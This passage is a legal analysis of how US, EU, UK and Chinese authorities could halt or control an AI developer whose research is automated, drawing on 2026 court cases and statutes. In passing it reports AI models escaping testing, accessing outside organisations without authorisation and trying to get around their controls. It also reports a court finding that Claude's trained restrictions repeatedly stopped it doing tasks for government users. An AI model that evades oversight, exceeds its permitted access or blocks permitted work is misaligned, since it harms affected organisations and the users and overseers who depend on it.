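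In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court voted five to four to uphold restrictions on entry from several countries, most of which had Muslim majorities. The immigration statute lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The majority accepted the government's security reasons even though Trump had made hostile statements about Muslims. A developer would point out that no statute gives the president such broad discretion over research by Americans, and that courts have traditionally deferred most to the president on immigration and foreign affairs.

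The Supreme Court upheld the third version of Trump's travel ban. A judge had blocked the first nationwide a week after Trump signed it, and officials later carried out a worldwide review and wrote a more careful order. After a warning that AI is automating AI research, officials who spent a few days documenting the danger before acting would have a better chance in court than those who acted first and looked for reasons later.

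### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic's 2026 litigation against the Pentagon shows how American judges handle a national-security order against a leading AI company. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with it.

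The Pentagon's formal designation relied on two statutes, which had to go to different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What officials can restrict | Supplies for sensitive national-security systems | An agency's purchases of covered information technology, including through subcontractors |
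| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the company sues | District court | The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation 17 days later, on 26 March. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had already conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. So the lawsuit narrowed the effect of Hegseth's order before Lin ruled.

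The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to decide Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, and denied it on 8 April. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. A government defending a research halt would quote that comparison, though it would fit less well in peacetime.

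Lin issued her final decision, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and a Pentagon memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic in writing that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

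Lin also found that officials should have heard from Anthropic before acting. The memo warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if officials had asked. Hegseth had also failed to properly consider less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but the official negotiating the contract wrote the memo. He finished the four-page document one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

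Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers under *Youngstown*. The company had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing, and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional power to give agencies such an instruction. A developer would have a stronger argument under *Youngstown* if a president ordered it to stop its research, because the order would direct a private business instead of the government's purchasing.

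In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work as needed. He also found that officials had notified Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and given it a fair chance to respond. On retaliation, he held that officials had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

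The two courts disagreed about the officials' motives, but they were also reviewing different measures. A company's refusal to sign a contract is a plausible reason to stop buying from it, but doesn't explain banning every contractor from private dealings with it. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that ban. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the broadest measures, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling is easier to defend as a decision about what the military must buy.

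On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot enforce the wider measures that Lin struck down.

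### The customer that sued over Fable

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes technology for litigation, sued over the export directive of June 2026, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable, that it needed Fable to build and run its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute and IEEPA. Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

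Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. How the case ended is unclear from public reports, but the withdrawal removed the order that Legion wanted cancelled. Judges usually dismiss a request for an injunction once there is nothing left to block. Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Lin accepted a similar argument in Anthropic's case, where the government said it had stopped the conduct but kept defending that conduct.

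A customer can challenge an order in court when the developer would rather negotiate. A developer that needs export licences or government contracts has good reasons not to sue the officials who grant them. But in the hypothetical case, nobody outside the developer uses its newest model, so halting its internal research would leave no customer in Legion's position. A foreign researcher whom officials had barred from the model might be able to sue instead.

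### Challenging an order as unauthorised or arbitrary

The developer's most direct argument would be that no statute allows the order. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, made this argument about the Fable directive in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, saying that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The government would reply that Congress chose broad words for emergency laws because it could not predict every danger. That reply is much more persuasive when officials use a power in an unfamiliar setting, such as allocating computing time, than when they ignore a limit in the statute.

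The developer could also argue that the order is arbitrary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, a judge can cancel an agency's action if officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict their own evidence. If officials relied on a finding as uncertain as METR's in November, the judge would not expect certainty but might ask why they had chosen a complete halt over closer monitoring. Officials would reply that judges should defer to expert predictions about national security.

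The export statute gives the government a stronger defence. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The developer could still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials had acted entirely outside their powers. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. The DPA has no comparable exemption from judicial review, so a poorly reasoned export letter is harder to challenge than an equally poor order under the DPA.

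An order signed by the president is also harder to challenge as arbitrary, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies but not the president. The developer would normally sue the officials carrying out the order, as the steel companies sued Sawyer.

### Challenging an order for lack of notice

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking someone's property or liberty without due process, which usually means a warning and a chance to reply. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to a national-security decision. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the judges held that they could still decide whether the procedure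 was constitutional. They ruled that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

The export statute's exemption would probably not prevent a claim like Ralls's. The company's reply could also correct a serious mistake, such as officials misreading a developer's job logs and counting thousands of routine software repairs as automated research.

The government can issue an order first and hear the company's objections afterwards if advance notice would defeat the order's purpose. For example, it can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice because the group might otherwise move the money. Officials could make the same argument about an order to keep model weights in the United States, since a copy could leave the country within hours of notice. They would find it harder to justify acting without notice for a halt lasting several months, unless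 they feared that the developer would use the notice period to finish a dangerous training run.

A developer that convinces a court it was denied proper notice may still be bound by the order. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before calling it a Chinese military company. Lin noted that the judges sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it because they had found only procedural errors. An AI developer that won in the same way might have to keep its research halted while officials wrote a better explanation.

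### Free speech and retaliation

A developer might argue that its code, model or research is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the panel ruled, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

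The case would help a developer whose researchers wanted to publish a method or share code with foreign colleagues. It would help less against an order halting experiments on chips, because the order would apply regardless of the ideas the experiments expressed. The case also applies less well to model weights than to source code, because people cannot read weights to learn what another person thinks.

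*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives developers a newer argument. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how social media companies remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression. An AI company could argue that deciding how its model should answer is similar. As Rozenshtein notes, several justices questioned how far the principle extends to algorithms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company's owners are expressing anything if they leave the choices to AI.

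Barrett's question is a problem for a company that automates its research, because its free-speech claim would get weaker as AI systems took over more of the work. The company can plausibly say that officials are interfering with its employees' scientific work if those employees choose the experiments and write up the results. But when AI agents choose the experiments, write the code and pass the results to other agents, it is hard to identify anyone whose speech the government has stopped.

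A developer could claim retaliation whether or not its model or code counts as speech. It would have to show that it had said something the Constitution protects, that the order would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the order. The government could still win by proving that it would have issued the order anyway. Its best evidence would be an independent evaluation that officials had commissioned before the company criticised them, together with similar orders to other companies in the same position. This defence would be much harder if the president insulted the developer online while announcing the halt.

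### Whether the courts can act in time

Even quick relief might come late for the developer. Anthropic got its injunction in California 17 days after suing. A 17-day halt would use up about a fifth of a three-month lead over a rival that could keep working. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision and lost. Ralls won its appeal 22 months after Obama's order.

Officials could also issue an order that expires before a court can hold a full hearing. If they halted the research for ten days, they might have time to inspect the data centre and secure the weights before a judge could decide on a preliminary injunction. Courts sometimes review an expired order if the government is likely to issue another that would also expire before they could review it. A ruling at that stage could settle the law for future orders, but it would not restore the research time the developer had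 lost.

Delays in judicial review do more damage when an order's effects can't be reversed. If a judge cancels a halt on research, the developer can restart its experiments, though a rival may have caught up. But if officials have already read the developer's research methods or deleted the only copy of a model, a later judgment cannot undo that. Judges should therefore be more willing to suspend a disclosure or deletion order for a few days than to suspend a temporary halt on research. They could also let only part of an order take effect, for example by allowing officials to copy records into an archive that stays sealed until after a hearing.

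A court decision could harm the public by coming too quickly or too slowly. A judge who lifted a justified halt after two days might let the research advance beyond officials' control. If review took months, an unjustified order could keep useful tools from hospitals or security teams, and officials could reuse a legally doubtful power before a court had ruled on it. When the government and the developer settle privately, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June 2026, the public may never learn whether the original order was lawful.

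People who think the government is doing too little after a warning have hardly any remedy in court. Almost all the statutes officials might use allow the president or an agency to act but don't require it, and American judges generally will not order officials to use a discretionary power. A developer, by contrast, could ask a judge to lift an unlawful halt to its research on the day it was ordered.

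## European Union and United Kingdom powers

The European Union (EU) has a law about AI models themselves, the AI Act of 2024, whereas American officials would have to adapt laws about other dangers. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. But it regulates products, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Britain's broadest power is a general emergency statute, which ministers could use to stop a laboratory's work within a day if the danger met the statute's conditions.

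### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's strictest duties concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, gives the Commission, the EU's executive, three powers over these developers:

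- Under Article 91 it can demand the developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
- Under Article 92 its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to comply, to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the EU as a whole.

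All three articles use the word "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 is clearer about testing than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because it expressly lets officials examine the model itself. It is less clear about physical access. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a draft amendment that would have given AI Office inspectors access to premises, employees and data, much as in competition cases, but Article 92 still mentions only technical access.

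That draft was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that began to apply on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The package left the wording of Articles 91 to 93 unchanged. Before the EU adopted it, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the package's main delay would not directly affect these powers, because the delay concerned high-risk AI systems and not general-purpose models.

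The Commission could use its AI Act enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It prefers to start with technical talks, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Few people are available to read the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, while a report that Lawfare cites recommended at least 160 supervisors by 2030.

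### Whether the Act covers internal use

Several provisions seem to exclude the hypothetical developer's newest model from the Act because the developer has not released it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

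*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out a way around these exclusions. To use a model for research, the developer has to connect it to code, chips and other tools, which turns it into what the Act calls an AI system. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this reading, the Act covers the model from the day the developer starts using it for research. Article 2(8) would still exclude the new model it is helping to build.

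Pistillo also doubts that the exclusion for scientific research would help a frontier developer. The AI Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, but defines neither. The EU's chemicals regulation makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. Using thousands of chips to build a company's next commercial model is closer to product development.

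The argument's weakest step is its reliance on recital 97. A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that rule to dismiss a different recital that would widen the research exclusion, and the developer could use it equally well against recital 97. The articles define placing a model on the market as first making it available there, which does not fit well with a company using a model on its own servers.

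The same recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* gives in full, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission therefore interpreted the exemption as not covering such models in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). That supports the Commission's case against a frontier developer, though only a court can settle the question.

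It also matters where the developer does its research. If it ran all its automated research on American servers with American staff, the Commission would struggle to convince a judge that it had put anything into service "in the Union". The Commission would have a much stronger argument if the developer had a data centre in the Netherlands or a research team in Paris.

### The first enforcement cases

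The Commission's statements about unreleased models differ. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an official speaking anonymously told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official made an exception for a model that escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The two positions are compatible for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the Commission could wait for the release and then ask what the developer had done beforehand, but neither helps much with a model that is never sold.

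The Commission is testing the exception on two incidents from the summer of 2026, the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It sent formal requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month.

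Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. His reading of "putting into service" is strong, because the phrase suggests a deliberate act. But the exemption for development and testing in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is no longer in a simulation.

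Even if the Commission wins these cases, they may not clarify much about how the law applies to the hypothetical developer, because its model has not escaped or harmed anyone in Europe. The model is only doing research faster than officials would like.

### From information to a halt

The Commission could probably get the developer to disclose a lot. The developer presumably sells older models in the EU, and officials can ask how it manages their risks. If it has signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show compliance, it has promised to report more. Pistillo points out that the Code lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must describe how they have used a model to develop other models and how they plan to develop the model itself over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to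 do so.

The Code also contains something close to a promise to halt. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, may proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the company makes that judgement first, and the Commission would have to show that it was unreasonable. Companies can also fail to report. Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged one case, in which OpenAI did not file a required report about models that escaped from testing in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

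Compelling a halt would be harder. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". All three remedies apply to models on the market, and the hypothetical developer has only its older models there. To pause automated research, the Commission would have to argue that a pause is a risk-reduction measure, which it could do because Article 93 does not list which measures qualify. But it would first need to evaluate the model and find a serious risk to the EU, and the developer could refuse access, risk a fine and argue in court that the Act does not apply.

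The Commission would have more practical influence over the older models. Threatening to restrict them might persuade the developer to slow down if it valued its European customers more than a few months of research. Officials would still need a reason related to those models, and the developer could challenge a restriction imposed for another purpose.

### European crisis laws

The EU has other laws for emergencies, but they mostly help governments to get more of something that is scarce.

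The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which the EU adopted after member states closed borders and competed for supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, has applied since 29 May 2026. If a crisis severely disrupts the movement of goods, services or people within the EU, the Council of national ministers can activate an emergency mode. The Commission may then ask companies to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company can decline, which it could not normally do with a rated order in the United States. A warning alone would be unlikely to lead the Council to activate the emergency mode, because fast research inside one company does not disrupt trade between member states.

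That Act leaves out semiconductors because the Chips Act of 2023 covers them. Once the Council declares a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can require some chip factories to fill priority orders for sectors such as health, energy and defence. The power covers factories that have a special status under the Chips Act or that agreed to accept such orders as a condition of public support. It does not cover data centres, so officials could not use it to redirect the developer's installed chips.

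Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Council a flexible power to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short. The Council acts by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, and the European Parliament does not vote. In 2022 the Council used the article to set a target of cutting gas consumption by 15 per cent, which it could later make compulsory. In December 2025 it used the article to stop Russia's frozen central bank assets from leaving the EU.

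The gas regulation is a better precedent for slowing research than anything under the Defense Production Act, because its purpose was to make people use less. But it responded to a gas shortage in 2022, whereas to cap the computing power that companies use for automated research, the Council would have to describe a danger to safety as an economic problem. That would be plausible if AI agents were already disrupting banks or power supplies, but much less so if the Council's only evidence was an evaluation of one company's progress. The Parliament, which sued in 2025 over the use of Article 122 for defence loans, might well object too.

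The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and under Article 2(3) the AI Act does not affect their powers in this field. A government could therefore act against a data centre on its territory under its own law without waiting for the EU. EU law could still limit what it did, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

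### The Dutch order over Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia in 2025 showed how quickly a member state can act, and what consequences may follow. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owned it, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran it. Dutch officials feared that he was moving Nexperia's technology and production capacity to China.

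On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used in this way before. The law lets a minister ensure that essential goods are available in an emergency. For one year, Nexperia and its subsidiaries could not move assets, transfer intellectual property, or change their business operations or staff without his approval. He did not take ownership of the company, and its factories kept running.

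Separately, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Zhang at the start of October and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Some of Nexperia's executives had asked it to intervene. The court acted under company law, which did not require an emergency, though people often confuse its decision with the minister's order.

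China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Nexperia finished about 70 per cent of its chips in China, so carmakers around the world began to run short of them, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch order, made under a law on the availability of goods, had led to a shortage within weeks. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after talks between President Trump and President Xi. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill.

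Suspending the minister's emergency order after seven weeks did not restore Wingtech's control, because the measures from the ordinary court case stayed in place. Months later, in February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. By then, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit had stopped cooperating, and the headquarters had stopped supplying the silicon wafers that the Chinese factory turned into finished chips.

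If one of the hypothetical developer's foreign data centres were in the Netherlands, an order like Karremans's could help with security by forbidding the developer to ship chips out of the country or hand its methods to an affiliate elsewhere. Using the Goods Availability Act to halt experiments would be harder, because the Act is about keeping goods available and a halt would not do that. Karremans read the Act broadly enough to cover patents and personnel decisions, but he suspended the order before a court had ruled on that reading.

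Retaliation might also come from a different country. China could hurt Nexperia's customers because it controlled a late stage of production. The hypothetical developer depends on chips from Taiwan and probably on an American head office, so the Dutch government would have to worry most about the United States. American officials would be unlikely to retaliate if they had asked for the order, but they might if they wanted the research to continue.

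### British emergency regulations

Suppose an American-owned laboratory in London has automated most of its research and keeps its newest model in-house. The strongest power available to British ministers is to make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare has a closed list of forms. They include loss of life, illness, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, energy, communications, transport or health services. Ministers must then satisfy three conditions:

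1. The emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.

Ministers can duplicate existing powers if relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. They can also do so if it would take too long to find out whether existing law is adequate. This would be valuable after a warning about AI, since lawyers could easily spend weeks on that question.

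The Act's list of harms does not include automated research, but the government could point out that an emergency includes a situation that threatens serious damage, so it need not wait for the damage to occur. Ministers would have a good case if evaluators found that the laboratory's model could attack hospitals or the power grid and that its developers were losing the ability to supervise it. Knowing only that research was moving at twice its earlier pace would give them a poor case, because the Act requires a threat serious and urgent enough to justify regulations now, even if the faster pace might eventually lead to one of the listed harms.

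If the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. They can prohibit specified activities, requisition or destroy property with or without compensation, deploy the armed forces, and change other legislation. Ministers could order the London laboratory to stop using AI systems to design experiments, put officials in its data centre, or take over the data centre. No American statute in force gives a president such a broad choice of measures.

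Each provision of the emergency regulations must be appropriate and in proportion to the danger. The regulations cannot require military service, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create prison sentences longer than three months. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The government must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold.

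A halt could thus begin on the day of the warning, with a vote in Parliament within about a week. That would give Parliament faster control than Congress has over an American emergency. A government with a large majority in the House of Commons would probably win the vote there, but it would have to explain its evidence to do so.

The laboratory could also go to court. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash emergency regulations that break the conditions or breach human rights, including the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions. A requisition without payment would therefore be risky, despite the words "with or without compensation". However, Britain has no equivalent of the American rule that every taking requires just compensation.

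No government has made regulations under Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers instead used public health law and a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in less than a week. They argued that the 2004 Act was for dangers the government could not foresee in time to legislate. The same argument might count against using the Act for AI, because ministers have had public warnings since at least June 2026. The argument would be weaker if a single evaluation revealed a sudden change at a particular laboratory.

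### Control over deals and know-how

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has a much longer record of use. It lets the government examine acquisitions that may endanger national security and block them, unwind them or attach conditions. It applies to buyers from every country, including the UK.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers assets as well as companies, including ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, source code and algorithms. Model weights would almost certainly count as assets. In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although no business was being sold. That November it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, which it had taken over the year before.

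While officials assess a deal, the government can issue an interim order to stop the parties from completing it or sharing sensitive information. An assessment can take 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, and longer if the parties agree. A final order can last indefinitely, but must be necessary and proportionate to the risk the deal creates. People who break an order can be imprisoned for up to five years, compared with up to three months for breaking emergency regulations.

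The government can use the Act only if someone gains control of something. The London laboratory developed its own methods and models rather than acquiring them, and automating its research does not involve a deal, so ministers could not use the Act to order it to stop.

They could use it to keep the results in Britain. If the laboratory planned to send its newest weights to an affiliate abroad, the affiliate would gain the use of an asset, which can count even when the transfer is within one corporate group. An interim order could keep the weights in London while officials assessed the risk. The American parent might argue that it already controlled everything its laboratory owned, so nothing would change hands. That argument would be stronger if the weights were going to the parent itself than if they were going to a separate affiliate that had never had the model.

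A new investment in the laboratory would give ministers another chance to impose conditions. If a cloud company offered a billion pounds' worth of computing time in return for a 30 per cent stake, the government could approve the deal on condition that the investor had no access to the weights or the research. It might also want to limit how much of the new compute went to automated research. That limit would be easier to defend if the danger came from the investor's involvement than if ministers would have been just as worried about the laboratory without it.

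### Directions to data centres

A third British power would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. In January 2026, the House of Commons gave the bill its second reading, the first main debate and vote. Ministers cannot use its powers until Parliament passes it and they bring the relevant part into force.

As introduced, the bill extends existing cyber security rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The technology secretary could direct a regulated company to take particular steps when a threat to its networks endangered national security. The steps would have to be necessary and proportionate. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

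These thresholds would cover any site that trains frontier models, including one that serves nobody outside the company. After a warning, the technology secretary could direct the London laboratory's data centre to disconnect from the internet, check who had copied the weights, or admit a specialist to inspect its defences. If the laboratory rented its chips, the secretary could direct the landlord or cloud company.

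The legal basis for a direction to stop the research would be much more doubtful, because the bill is about protecting networks from attack or failure. The government could argue that an AI system with access to its own training code threatens the network it runs on. This would be fairly persuasive if the system had already tried to get around its controls, as OpenAI's models did in July. If the system was well-behaved and was only improving its successors quickly, ministers would have to use emergency regulations instead and persuade Parliament to approve them within the week.

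## Chinese state powers over domestic AI research

Chinese leaders could halt a laboratory's research without a vote in the legislature, whereas a British government would have to win one in Parliament within about a week. Chinese leaders could also intervene in more ways, using emergency statutes, ordinary regulation, or the Communist Party's influence over companies, some of which the state partly owns. The emergency statutes are narrower than this range of powers might suggest, and officials would probably rely more on the Party's influence.

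Suppose a private laboratory in Shanghai has automated most of its research and keeps its newest model in-house.

### What the emergency statutes allow

Three Chinese statutes cover emergencies that might involve the laboratory. The table mentions the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee, which acts for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, between its annual sessions.

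| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm | Governments from county level up, or the State Council in the gravest cases | Closures, suspension of dangerous business activity, demands for information, requisition |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010, revised 2026) | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | The Standing Committee, though the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first if the threat is direct | Requisition, military research and production, control of networks and energy |
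| National Security Law (2015) | A major event that endangers national security | The Party's national security leadership directs the response, and state bodies make any formal declaration | Emergency plans and controls, with wider limits on rights after a declaration |

Officials in a laboratory's district could act before the national leadership under the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (National People's Congress, 2024). The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents. Article 73 lets officials close premises, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse (Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024).

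But the Article 73 powers apply only after a disaster, accident or public health event. Officials would have a sound basis for switching off the servers if the laboratory's AI agents had broken into a hospital's computers, and a much weaker one if an evaluation had found that the research was speeding up.

Officials also have some preventive powers. Article 33 requires local governments to inspect anything likely to cause an accident and to order the company responsible to take precautions. The wording applies most obviously to sites like chemical plants, but it does not exclude data centres. Officials could plausibly order the laboratory to disconnect its AI agents from the internet. A complete halt would be harder to justify as a precaution, because Article 10 requires officials to match measures to the likely harm and, where several would work, to favour the one that best protects the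 rights of people and companies.

Officials can also demand information needed for the emergency response and requisition equipment or premises. They must return the property afterwards and pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for requisitioning, damaging or losing it. If a company disobeys, officials first order it to comply and then impose administrative penalties if the consequences are serious.

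For the most extreme cases, Article 103 refers to a state of emergency, which the Standing Committee or the State Council can declare if ordinary emergency measures are not enough. The Standing Committee could then write new rules for that emergency. China did not declare a state of emergency even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Whether the national emergency plan covers AI

In Xinhua's text of China's February 2025 national emergency plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, "artificial intelligence security" appears only in a list of things for officials to monitor, alongside the weather, animal diseases and unusual financial activity. The plan's list of emergency types does not mention AI. AI is therefore less prominent in the plan than *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests when it argues that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

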